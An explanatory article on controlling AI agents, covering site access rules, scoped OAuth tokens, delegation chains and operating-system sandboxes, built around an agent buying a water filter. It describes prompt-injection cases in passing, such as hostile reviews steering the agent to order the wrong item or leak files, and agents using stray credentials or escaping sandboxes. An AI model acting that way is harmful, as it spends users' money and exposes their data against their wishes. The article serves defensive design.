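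A service seems entitled to refuse an agent for what it does, such as breaking request limits, leaking credentials or placing orders that customers disown. Refusing an agent only because of who made it is harder to defend, especially for a dominant shop with its own agent. A small shop that turns agents away does little harm, because users can buy elsewhere. A bank has stronger grounds for caution than either shop, although its customers can't switch banks as easily as they can switch shops.

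Goldman, who has taught such cases for years, expects no easy answer. If the law enforces every website's wishes, people may face legal risk on sites whose terms they have never read, but if it enforces none, websites have little help against visitors they have good reason to exclude. He also warns that website owners tend to claim more power to exclude visitors than they need.

### Why robots.txt is a poor fit

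Websites have had a way to state rules for automated visitors since 1994. The owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at a fixed address, and crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, are supposed to read it before they fetch anything else. An internet standard of 2022 defines the format. The file for the water filter shop might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /basket
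Disallow: /account
Allow: /account/help

User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /
```

The first group applies to every crawler without its own group. It disallows the basket and account pages but allows the help page, because the longest matching rule takes precedence. The second group disallows the whole site for one named crawler. The file has no effect on a program that ignores it, and the standard says that its rules are not a form of access authorization.

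These rules suit a crawler, which visits thousands of pages that no particular user requested. The shop closes its basket pages because they are useless in search results. But an agent buying the water filter has to open the basket. If it obeyed the file, it could read about the filter but not buy it. The shop may never have thought about agents when it wrote the rule.

Operators have used this mismatch to argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to them. Google tells website owners that its fetchers generally ignore the file when a user has asked for the page. This is reasonable if the user wants one page, since her browser wouldn't consult the file either, but less so if her one request sends an agent to 400 pages in a minute, which to the shop looks much like crawling.

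The format also cannot express most of the rules a shop would want to set for agents. It can only allow or block addresses for visitors identified by a name they choose themselves. It has no way to allow searching but not ordering when both use the same address, to admit agents that sign their requests, or to set different rules for a logged-in customer's agent. Some sites add a line asking crawlers to wait between requests, but that line isn't in the standard and not every crawler follows it.

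The proposed successors mostly deal instead with what happens to content after a program has fetched it. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, let site owners specify separately whether others may use their pages for search, as input to an AI model's answer, or to train a model. An IETF working group has been drafting a standard vocabulary for such preferences. Really Simple Licensing, backed by several publishers, adds licence terms and prices. A news site might reasonably use any of these to deal with agents that summarise its articles. They are of little use to a shop owner who is happy for anyone to read the prices but wants to control who places orders.

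A more suitable rule would set conditions for each type of action. The shop could let any agent search and read product pages up to a certain rate, and let an agent in a customer's session fill her basket. It could accept an order only if the agent's operator has identified itself or the customer has approved the purchase herself. To make honest labelling worthwhile, the shop would also have to promise not to refuse an agent merely for identifying itself as an agent. For now, the shop would have to write this rule into its terms of service and enforce it in its own code, and agent operators would have to read each shop's terms separately.

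## Delegating limited authority to an agent

Once the shop has let the agent in, the agent needs authority to order one water filter for at most €40. If it works in the user's logged-in browser, it can do everything in the shop that she can. She can also give it access in other ways, which differ in what the shop can see, what she can revoke later, and what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent.

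### Passwords, hidden passwords and tokens

The simplest way to delegate authority is for the user to give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about agent identity, reports that people commonly do this with both personal and work accounts. The password then becomes part of the model's input, so a hostile page could trick the model into revealing it. The shop sees an ordinary login. To end the agent's access, the user has to change her password, or recover the account if a hijacked agent has already changed it.

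1Password, which makes a password manager, introduced a safer method in October 2025. When the agent reaches a login page, the user approves a request on her own device, for example with her fingerprint. 1Password then sends the password through an encrypted channel to the agent's browser, which fills in the form. The model receives confirmation that the login succeeded but never receives the password. Password managers normally fill in a password only on the site it belongs to, so they should not fill it in if someone tricks the agent into visiting a fake copy of the shop's site.

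*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) would make this separation a general rule that the language model must never have access to credentials. Hidden filling complies if the browser also keeps the completed field out of the screenshots and page code that the model receives. But it doesn't protect the account, because after the login the agent can do anything the user's session allows. The shop still can't tell the agent's actions from hers. She can refuse to approve the next login, but she has to end the open session separately.

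For the same purpose, companies often use a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service and adds the credential to each request. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a proxy that adds the credential to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". A hijacked agent can't leak the credential but can still use it through the proxy. Thakker would give each agent its own identity at the proxy and restrict which destinations the agent can reach.

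An agent with its own access token can work without the user's password or session. The user agrees to certain permissions, and the shop issues a token that grants only those.

| How the agent gets access | What the shop sees | What the user can revoke | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells it her password | A login by the user | The password, which she must then change everywhere she uses it | Anything in the account, and pass the password on |
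| A password manager fills in the password | A login by the user | Future logins, and the open session if the shop lets her end it | Anything in the account while the session lasts |
| The shop issues it a token | The user and, if the token names it, the agent | That token alone | Whatever the token permits until it expires |

The token is the best of these for the user, but she can choose it only if the shop offers it. NIST considers consumers a harder case than companies because a service has little control over an agent a customer brings. It expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easier one. At a small shop without tokens, hidden filling is probably her best option.

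### How OAuth works

Websites that wanted to import someone's contacts used to ask for her email password. OAuth, which the IETF published in its present version in 2012, replaced the password with a token, and most "connect your account" buttons now rely on it. For the water filter, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the shop's authorisation server, the part of the shop that issues tokens, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
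2. The user logs in to the shop, reads the list and agrees to it.
3. The shop sends her browser back to the agent's software with a code that works once.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token over a direct connection to the shop.
5. The software attaches the token to each request it makes, and the shop's ordering system checks the token before it acts.

The user gives her password only to the shop. The weak point is step 2, where an agent that controls her browser could press "Agree" itself, so the approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't click, such as on her phone.

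OAuth calls the permissions scopes, which are short labels such as `orders:write` that each service defines for itself. An access token usually lasts for minutes or hours, but the shop may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that buys one filter doesn't need a refresh token, and Thakker told Help Net Security that storing one next to the agent amounts to keeping a long-lived secret there.

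Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. NIST recommends binding a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief also needs the key. Stolen tokens may become more of a problem as passkeys, which are keys on the user's device, replace passwords. SailPoint, which sells identity software, predicts in Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) that passkeys will account for over 45% of human logins in 2027 and that criminals will turn to tokens and API keys instead.

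A revoked token can keep working until it expires, because many services let each server check a token's signature without asking the authorisation server whether the user has revoked it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes partly as an alternative to revocation. A 30-minute token limits the damage from theft, but an agent can place many orders in 30 minutes, so the token should also limit the number of orders.

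### Naming both the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token may record which software requested it, but the service often treats requests made with it as the user's own. Token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that defines impersonation and delegation, can distinguish the agent from the user. The agent's software sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server returns a new token that identifies the user in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. If the software omits the actor token, the new token usually identifies only the user, and the agent is impersonating her.

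With both names in the token, the service can apply both sets of permissions. Under Thakker's rule, an agent doing a task for one person may do only what the agent and the person are both allowed to do. If the shop lets the user change her address but lets shopping agents only place orders, the agent can't change her address. He says an agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, should instead run under its own identity alone. For agents that change a company's infrastructure, he also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. The shop could likewise separate permission to fill a basket from permission to place the order.

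Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the user knew which agent she was authorising, since she may have consented earlier to a request that named only the operator's software. Under a 2025 IETF draft, known as the on-behalf-of-user draft, the software includes the agent's identifier in its first request, so the shop can name the agent when it asks for consent. The agent then has to prove its identity before the shop issues the token.

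### A token for one water filter

A scope such as `orders:write` can't express a €40 limit. Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard of 2023, lets software ask for permission in a structured form with amounts, products or account numbers. The standard defines the overall format and a few common fields. Each service defines the rest, so the purchase fields in this example are the shop's own:

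```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "aud": "api.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent.example" },
  "iat": 1796033100,
  "exp": 1796034900,
  "jti": "order-grant-7731",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3xV0..." },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "shop_purchase",
      "actions": ["place_order"],
      "max_orders": 1,
      "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "40.00" },
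      "subscription": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the system that may accept the token. The times are in seconds since 1970, so the token is valid from 10:05 to 10:35 on 30 November 2026. The `jti` field gives the token a unique number, and `cnf` contains a fingerprint of the agent's key. The authorisation server signs the whole token so that the agent can't raise its own limit. The shop would then decide as follows:

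| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One filter at €34, with €4 delivery | Accept | The total is €38 |
| The same filter with €9 express delivery | Refuse | The total is €43 |
| One filter with a delivery every three months | Refuse | The token rules out subscriptions |
| A second filter, ten minutes after the first order | Refuse | The agent has used its one order |
| A new delivery address for the account | Refuse | The token permits only orders |
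| The same order at 10:40 | Refuse | The token has expired |
| An order sent with a stolen copy of the token | Refuse | The thief lacks the agent's key |
| One coffee mug at €38 | Accept | The token doesn't name a product |

The shop can check most of these conditions by reading the token, but it has to keep a record to enforce the limit of one order. A token doesn't change when the agent uses it, so the shop has to store the token's number with the first order and look it up before accepting another. The shop has to check and store the number in a single step, or two requests that arrive at the same moment could both go through.

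With this token, the agent can buy the user a mug but can't sign her up for the subscription she never wanted, whether or not the shop ticks that box by default. It also can't spend €400, even if someone persuades it to try.

### What a permission leaves out

The shop accepts the mug order because the token permits placing orders and has no field for their purpose. Adding a product number would solve this, but the user doesn't know the number when she gives the instruction, and finding the right filter is part of the agent's job. The agent could search first, fill the basket and only then ask her to approve a token for that product at exactly €38. But she would have to be available halfway through the task, and she would see only the product the agent picked after reading the shop's reviews.

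Some purposes don't correspond to any field. If she lets the agent read her email to find the old filter's model number, reading a message from her doctor is the same operation as reading the receipt. Services rarely offer narrow permissions. Gmail's read-only permission, for example, covers the whole mailbox. Some services offer only an API key, a fixed password for software that often gives access to everything the API can do. Kasselman and colleagues consider fixed keys unsuitable for agents because they are usually long-lived, are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them.

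The agent may also discover an unforeseen need during the task. The filter might be sold out, or a discount code might be in her email. If the agent asks at the start for every permission it might need, the token becomes almost as broad as her session. If it asks for each one as the need arises, it keeps interrupting her, and NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them without thinking. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned set of actions once, as one attempt to reduce interruptions. A plan works less well when something unexpected happens, and handling the unexpected was the main reason for using an agent rather than a script.

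Broad access is riskier with agents than with older software because an agent looks for other ways to reach its goal when one fails. NIST notes that an agent with limited permissions might still find forgotten credentials and use them. A narrow token for the shop therefore gives little protection if the operator has left a broader one in a settings file the agent can read.

### Passing authority down a chain of agents

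A shopping agent may hand parts of the job to other agents, which run as separate programs and may belong to other companies. Least privilege applies to each of them. Suppose the user's token also permits looking up products and delivery dates. Her shopping agent chooses filter number 2207 and asks a checkout agent to buy it. The checkout agent then asks a delivery agent which days are available.

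| Link | Permitted actions | Ceiling | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to shopping agent | Look up products and delivery dates, place one order | €40 | 10:35 |
| Shopping agent to checkout agent | Look up delivery dates, place one order for filter 2207 | €38 | 10:20 |
| Checkout agent to delivery agent | Look up delivery dates for filter 2207 | No spending | 10:12 |

At each link, the new token may permit a request only if the previous token also permits it. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of requests that the three tokens permit, then P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁. For amounts and times, the authorisation server can enforce this by taking the lower of the two values. If the checkout agent, whose own token is limited to €38, requested a €60 token for the delivery agent, the server would issue one for at most €38 or refuse. In the chain above, a hijacked delivery agent could check which days are free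 but couldn't order anything.

The chain also deals with part of the mug problem. Once the shopping agent has chosen a filter, the checkout agent's token can specify it, so that hostile text on the checkout page can't change the product. The chain doesn't help if a fake review misled the shopping agent when it was choosing the filter.

Narrowing each token doesn't limit the total that several agents can spend. If the shopping agent gives two checkout agents €40 each to try two shops at once, each token stays within the user's limit, but together the agents can spend €80. A single shop's server can count both orders against the original token, but two separate shops wouldn't know about each other's orders. The shopping agent could split the budget in advance, but no shop sells a filter for €20. It has to wait for one shop's order to succeed or fail before trying the next, or rely on somebody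 who sees both payments, such as the payment provider.

Under the token exchange standard, the delivery agent's token can list the whole chain by placing one `act` field inside another:

```json
"sub": "customer-4821",
"act": {
  "sub": "delivery-agent.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checkout-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent.example" }
  }
}
```

The outermost agent in the nested list is the one making the request. Under the standard, the others are listed for information only, and the shop must not base access decisions on them. The authorisation server can choose whether to make the new token narrower than the old one. The list is useful after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't prove that anybody narrowed the authority along the way.

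*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a stronger record. The authorisation server signs an entry for each step, listing the agent that delegated, the time and a short summary of the task. The shop can then trace the authority back to something a person approved. Each sub-agent gets its token from the authorisation server, so the server must be available throughout the task, and whoever runs it can see how the operator divides its work. The proposal also writes permissions as small programs rather than lists of limits. Proving that one program never permits more than another is much harder than comparing €38 with €40.

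Having each agent pass its own token to the next would be simpler, but it would give the delivery agent the checkout agent's full authority. Thakker points out that every hop would also become another place to steal the token.

### Rules, drafts and NIST's tenets

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has authorisation rules based on OAuth, though the November 2025 version makes authorisation optional. If a server reached over the web requires it, that server must refuse tokens issued for other servers and must not pass the agent's token to a service behind it. If a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server can name the missing permission so that the agent's software can ask the user for it. These rules prevent the worst mistakes in a chain of services, but they don't make permissions narrower, because each server still defines its own scopes. Servers that run on the user's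 computer take their credentials from the local environment instead, and NIST complains that such credentials are often left unprotected in files and logs.

NIST points to another weakness in MCP, a feature called elicitation, which is used to ask the user for more information during a task. An attacker could use it to ask for the user's password, which would undo the benefit of the token. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but an attacker can ignore it.

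The IETF drafts have much less standing than the OAuth standards they build on. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

- **Kasselman and colleagues** come from companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. Their draft of July 2026 recommends how to combine existing standards and doesn't define new protocols. The authors intend it as an informational document, not a standard, and it runs until 7 January 2027.
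- **Liu and colleagues**, from Alibaba and Cisco, want theirs to become a standard, but the version of March 2026 expired on 17 September. It also relies on bearer tokens, which a thief could use.
- **The on-behalf-of-user draft** is likewise a proposal by individuals, and its 2025 versions have lapsed.

A developer could reasonably follow the advice of Kasselman and colleagues today, since most of it concerns existing standards. Building a product around the fields that Liu and colleagues propose would be riskier, because other companies may never support them.

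Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents in a NIST concept paper published on 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew about 650 responses, including one from 1Password. In *NIST and AI agents*, 1Password executives DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue that agent identity is several separate problems. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts such work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether to extend or replace existing standards, and the larger group favoured extending them.

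Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they require between them:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
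- A person becomes involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

NIST also wants access decisions to be deterministic, so that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. It rejects the idea that guardrails in the model are enough. To stop a confused deputy, it combines delegation, least privilege, separate rules and deterministic decisions, because none of them is sufficient alone. For example, the token for the water filter names the agent, limits it to one order and lets the shop's code make the access decision, yet a hostile review can still lead the agent to order a mug instead.

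NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Minimal access looks like the weakest point, because services must offer narrow permissions and someone must work out which ones a task needs. Traceability is also difficult when a chain of agents crosses company boundaries, and much of the work on that problem is still in draft. Temporary access is easier, since it needs little more than an expiry time and some discipline. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites ongoing comments ("SI" is the US government's new name for AI). NIST plans to test the tenets with commercial products and publish a guide with working examples.

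### Authorising an agent by its stated intent

Several proposals try to address the gap between operations and purposes by checking what the user intended. SailPoint expects companies to verify an agent's business purpose before every API call. The identity company iProov worries about agents that have a valid login when nobody has verified what they intend to do with it. Both companies have products to sell, but they describe the same problem as the mug example.

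The user's request first has to be translated into rules a computer can check. Kasselman and colleagues call the request a mission and expect a planning step to convert it into permissions, but they leave that step out of their draft. Liu and colleagues describe one way to do it. In their example, a user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to her basket on the night of 11 November, when Chinese shops hold large sales. The agent's model interprets "cheap" as at most $50 and writes a formal rule. The authorisation server shows the user a sentence describing the operation, she clicks to approve it, and the server signs a record of the sentence and the click. The shop then enforces the rule.

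The record helps in a dispute, because it shows what the user approved and can indicate how much the agent added to her words. She can also catch a bad interpretation before the agent acts on it. But in the draft's own example, the sentence she approves doesn't match the rule the shop enforces. The sentence allows the agent to add items under $50 to the basket during the promotion. The rule only limits each transaction to $50, so taken alone it would also allow the agent to buy something, or to make 20 transactions of $50 each. The example is only a sketch, and a real rule would presumably be longer, but few users could read the rule and notice the difference. It would be safer for the server to generate the sentence from the rule's fields with a fixed template than to let a model write it.

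Whether an attacker can deceive the check depends largely on when it happens. If the agent writes the rule straight after hearing the user's instruction, it has not yet read any reviews, so nobody at the shop could have influenced it. The shop's software then applies the rule mechanically, whatever the page says. This is a strong reason to fix as much as possible at the start. The agent can fix the price, the number of orders and the subscription then, but not the product, which it can choose only after reading what strangers have written.

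A check of the purpose before each call is easier to defeat. If the agent states its own purpose, a hijacked agent can claim to be buying a water filter while it orders the mug. A second model could compare the order with the user's original instruction, but some of the text it reads comes from the seller, who could name a mug "replacement water filter". The operator can reduce the risk by showing the second model only the instruction and a few fields of the order, without reviews or descriptions. The operator can't remove the product's name, because the model would then have nothing to compare with the instruction.

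A second model will also make ordinary mistakes. For example, it may reject a sealing ring that the filter needs because the user never mentioned one, and she would then have to approve it herself.

These checks are still worth having, provided they can only refuse requests the token permits, not allow requests it forbids. Then, even if someone deceives the second model, the agent can't spend more than €40 or place a second order. A good second model would probably block the order for the mug before it reached the shop. A filter of the wrong size is harder to catch, because it matches the instruction, the price and the token, and the user may not notice until she tries to install it.

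## Confining an agent inside the operating system

The token for the water filter limits what the agent can do at the shop but not on the user's computer. If the agent runs there, it may have access to her tax returns, and a review containing hostile instructions might get it to open one and paste the contents into a web form. The operating system is well placed to prevent this because programs go through it to open a file, start another program or contact a server.

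### Permissions made for other kinds of software

On a desktop computer, a program normally has the same access as the person who started it. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that this extends to anything the program starts. If an agent runs a Python script, the script can reach whatever the user's account can reach, unless another control stops it. This is tolerable for a word processor, which mostly opens the files its user picks, but an agent writes new commands for each task that nobody has reviewed.

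Phones are much stricter. They keep apps apart so that a malicious torch app can't read someone's bank balance. But an agent is useful largely because it works across apps. To replace the filter, it might find the old model number in an email, compare prices in a browser and order in the shop's app. Strict isolation would prevent this, while the usual desktop rules would allow it but also let the agent do many other things.

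Telling an agent to leave other files alone isn't enough, because the model may misread the instruction or a prompt injection may override it. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle that "An agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, a coding agent updating a website needs to change the site's files and read the live server's configuration, but it might edit the configuration as a shortcut and break the site. The edit could be a reasonable way to complete the task and still exceed what the developer meant to allow. Windows should therefore block it regardless of what the model decides.

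### Separate accounts for agents in Windows

Windows has long let several people share a computer with separate accounts. Microsoft adapted this for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent and the programs it operates run under a separate agent account, which distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. Windows creates the account only when someone turns on the agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop. The agent works there in the background while the user does something else.

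Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes how the preview worked in December 2025. An administrator had to turn the feature on, which enabled it for everyone who used the computer. The agent account had limited access to the user's profile, the folder where Windows keeps a user's documents and many program settings. The agent could request access to six folders in the profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The agent could also open any folder open to all accounts and use any app installed for all users.

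This is much better than full access, but the agent got all six folders together, for both reading and writing. If it needed an old receipt from Documents, it could also read and delete the user's photographs. It would be safer to let her pick the receipt in an ordinary file dialog and give the agent only that file.

An agent running under a separate account would also start its browser without the user's sessions, because browsers usually keep cookies in a part of the profile outside the six folders. She would have to log in to the shop again, but if she logs in only there, the agent has no open session for her email or bank.

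Some bugs in the preview came from treating the agent as a second person at the computer. Windows would not sleep while the agent had an active conversation, and anyone who tried to shut down could get a warning that "Someone else is still using this PC."

Windows also confines MCP servers, through which other software offers functions to agents. Developers can register these servers with Windows so that agents on the computer can find them. By default, Windows runs registered servers in an agent session too, with access only to approved resources. This should prevent a faulty or hijacked server from reading files the user hasn't approved, although it can still misuse the approved ones.

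### What an Execution Container enforces

Microsoft released an early preview of a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026 and made the system generally available on 7 October. A container here is an environment in which a program can reach only what a policy lists. A developer can put the whole agent in a container, or just the code that the agent's model writes.

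Suppose the agent writes a short Python script to search the user's receipts for the filter's model number. In the format of the June preview, its policy might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": [
      "C:\\Users\\me\\Documents\\Receipts",
      "C:\\Python"
    ],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\AgentTemp"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
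  "timeoutMs": 30000
}
```

The script can read the receipts and the Python software it runs on, write temporary files in one folder, and run for at most 30 seconds. It has no network access, so it can't send the receipts anywhere. According to Microsoft's documentation for the preview, a policy can also control access to the clipboard, the display and graphical windows.

MXC translates the policy into the controls of the chosen container. The lightest kind on Windows uses AppContainer, an older mechanism that runs a program under a restricted identity. When the program tries to open a file, Windows checks the permissions of that identity as well as the user's. If the script tried to open her tax return, it would get an error, whether the attempt came from a bug, a misunderstanding or a malicious instruction in a receipt. The agent can't add the tax return to the list because it doesn't control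 the policy. According to IlSoftware.it, the same policy format works on macOS and Linux, where MXC relies on those systems' own restrictions.

Developers can choose between several levels of isolation, which Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced:

- **A process container** encloses a program within the user's own session. It starts quickly, so it suits a coding agent that runs many short commands, but it has no desktop of its own.
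- **A session container** has a separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard. The agent can't type into the user's windows or imitate them on her screen. June's preview covered only sessions without an interactive desktop, but the October release gives the agent a graphical environment for operating apps.
- **A Linux container** runs tools made for Linux on a Windows computer. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that each container session runs inside a Linux virtual machine with its own virtual disk.
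- **A micro-VM** is a small virtual machine that the processor's hardware helps to isolate. Microsoft recommends it for sensitive data or untrusted code, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. It was still experimental in October.

For companies, Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a cloud PC entirely separate from the user's machine.

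A policy that is too strict stops the agent from doing its job, and it's hard to predict which files a program will need. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes that help developers with this problem. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and reports each refusal. Permissive mode allows and records them, although Windows' other protections still apply. The reports cover only process containers on Windows.

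These reports list the files an agent used, which may include files it didn't need. An agent that opened 300 documents to find one receipt would leave 300 entries in the report, and a developer in a hurry might allow them all. Permissive mode is also a poor choice for a test on real personal files, because the policy doesn't prevent damage while the developer is still working out its rules.

There is little public evidence of how well MXC withstands attacks. In June, Microsoft warned that some policies the software generated were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Microsoft said it would fix the permissive policies before a wider release. Filtering by network address and blocking a particular path also did not work on Windows at the time, though according to the October announcement, developers can now specify network destinations. Origin studied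 the preview's code and documented how the isolation was built, but not whether it withstood attacks.

Limited coverage is a bigger problem for an ordinary user. Clubic emphasises that MXC protects only agents whose developers have built it in, and only the tasks those developers isolate. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already support it, and Anthropic's Claude Code was due to follow. A downloaded shopping agent that doesn't use MXC may run with all of the user's access. Phones avoid this problem because the operating system isolates every app, whether or not its developer asks for it.

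Even a supported agent may be only partly confined. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which a coding agent runs in the user's session, while the commands and code it runs can go into containers. The agent's own program presumably still has the user's full access when it acts outside a container.

Companies will soon have more control over how agents are confined than home users. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let administrators manage process containers through Intune, its tool for managing company computers. Administrators could then set their own limits on an agent, regardless of what its developer chose.

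### Android's function permission and virtual screen

Android offers an agent two ways to work across apps. One is AppFunctions, which are actions that apps declare and Android indexes. An assistant can use them to place an order through a shop's app without seeing its screen, but it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to call another app's functions. When Android 16 introduced the permission in 2025, Google's documentation limited it to privileged system apps, which come with the phone and have rights that ordinary downloaded apps can't get. Users therefore couldn't grant the permission to an assistant from the app store, even one they trusted.

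This protects people from a malicious app that tricks them into tapping "Allow", but a trusted assistant can still misunderstand an instruction. The shop's developer can limit the damage by offering a function to search for filters but none to delete the account.

If an app offers no suitable function, Gemini may be able to operate the app through its screen. Google allows this only for apps on its list and runs them in a virtual window, separate from what the phone is displaying. The user can keep using her phone, check the agent's progress, and stop it or take over. Gemini works only with the contents of that window, so it should not see a message from her doctor that arrives while it is shopping.

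The virtual window doesn't limit what Gemini can do inside the app. The app is presumably the one the user installed and logged in to, so Gemini can reach her saved cards and order history. A Windows session container gives the agent a new account where it has to log in again. Android's design is more convenient for buying a water filter but does less to keep the agent away from the rest of her shop account.

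### What Apple's systems allow

As of late 2026, Apple appears to reserve most work across iPhone apps for its own software. An agent that the user downloads can declare its own App Intents for Siri and Shortcuts to run, but it ordinarily can't call another app's intents or tap buttons in that app. It can see other apps only if the user shares her screen with it. She could build a shortcut that passes the agent's answer to another app, but she would have to plan the steps herself.

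Apps can also set conditions on their own actions. For example, the shop's developer can require the phone to be unlocked before Siri places an order. This helps if a stranger picks up the phone, though not if the user has unlocked it and the agent makes a mistake.

The iPhone gives a downloaded agent little opportunity to damage other apps or do useful work in them. The agent can still shop on the web, either in a browser inside its own app or on its operator's server. If it uses the server, the phone's restrictions have little effect.

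Macs are much more open. macOS asks before an app reads the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder, records the screen, or controls other apps. Its automation permission is unusually narrow because it applies to one app sending commands to one other app, so the user can let an agent control the Safari browser but not Mail. Apps from the Mac App Store must also run in a sandbox, where the user gives an app access to a file by choosing it in the usual dialog.

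But this protection depends partly on how the agent starts. If the user runs a coding agent from Terminal, the Mac's command window, macOS generally treats the agent's requests as coming from Terminal. If she gave Terminal access to her whole disk years ago for another purpose, the agent would have that access too.

### The accessibility permission

Agents that can't get special access from Apple or Google can ask the user for an older permission, the one that lets screen readers on Android and macOS read other apps' screens and press their buttons. With it, an agent can read the accessibility tree of whatever app is open and operate that app, even if neither the phone maker nor the app's developer has prepared for agents.

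The permission is far too broad for one purchase. An agent given it to use the shop's app can also read private messages and one-time login codes, and press buttons in a banking app. On Android, banking malware has used it for years to watch for passwords and approve transfers. Some has also used it to tap "Allow" on requests for further permissions. An attacker who hijacked an honest agent would have the same abilities.

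Android has added some defences. It makes the permission harder to turn on for many apps that people install from outside an app store, and Google's store requires apps that aren't accessibility tools to explain why they need it. Since Android 14, an app can also hide sensitive parts of its screen from any service that isn't an accessibility tool. A bank could use this to hide account numbers from a shopping agent while still letting a screen reader read them aloud.

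This becomes difficult when the agent is a blind person's accessibility tool. If Android hides her account number from the agent, she can't use it for banking, but showing the number exposes it to every risk that comes with a language model. Withdrawing the permission from all agents would hurt people who have few alternatives. It would be better to let the user choose which apps the agent can see and to end its access when the task is over. On a phone that allows only all-or-nothing access, she would do better to use a website for the water filter and leave the permission off.

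### Comparing the levels of isolation

| Where the agent runs | What a mistaken agent could damage | What useful work is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Any file she can change and any account that is open in her browser | None |
| A separate account on her computer | Shared folders and any account she logs in to there | Work in her open windows, with her existing logins or on files she hasn't shared |
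| A container | The files and services its policy allows, and more if the agent escapes | Anything the developer forgot to allow |
| A virtual machine | Whatever she copies or shares into it, and any account she logs in to there | Direct use of her installed apps, some speed and memory |
| A cloud computer | The files and accounts available on that machine | Most work with local files and devices, and all work without a connection |

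The categories overlap. For example, MXC's session container uses a separate account, and its Linux container runs in a virtual machine. The name is a weaker guide to safety than what the agent shares with the rest of the computer. In its guidance on ordinary Windows containers, Microsoft observes that an application might as well run directly on the host if its container shares too much, and that a container that shares too little becomes indistinguishable from a virtual machine. A virtual machine can also share too much. If an agent inside it can write to the user's Documents folder, the virtual machine does not protect the documents there.

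Stronger isolation mainly helps when a program tries to break out. Programs in a process container share the operating system's core with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that core could let one escape. A virtual machine has its own core, so an attacker would usually have to break through another layer. This matters more for an agent that runs code from strangers than for one that shops online, where the most likely mistakes, such as buying the wrong item, don't require an escape.

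Running the agent on a cloud computer protects the user's laptop best, but it puts her session with the shop, and perhaps her card details, on a machine she doesn't control. A company can start each task on a fresh machine and discard it afterward. For someone who just wants to buy a water filter, a separate account on her own computer seems a better compromise, provided the account has a clean browser and she can share a single file with it.

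### What the water-filter task needs

If the user already knows the model number, the agent doesn't need any of her files. Otherwise it needs to read one receipt. In either case, it also needs somewhere to save the order confirmation, a browser without her other sessions, and a connection to the shop.

| Resource | What the agent gets | What it doesn't get | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One receipt to read, one empty folder to write in | Other documents, photographs, saved passwords | It reveals what is on the receipt |
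| Apps | A browser logged in to the shop | Email, banking, system settings | It misuses her account at the shop |
| Network | The shop, its payment company, the servers that deliver its pages, and the agent's model | Every other address | It sends data to one of the permitted addresses |

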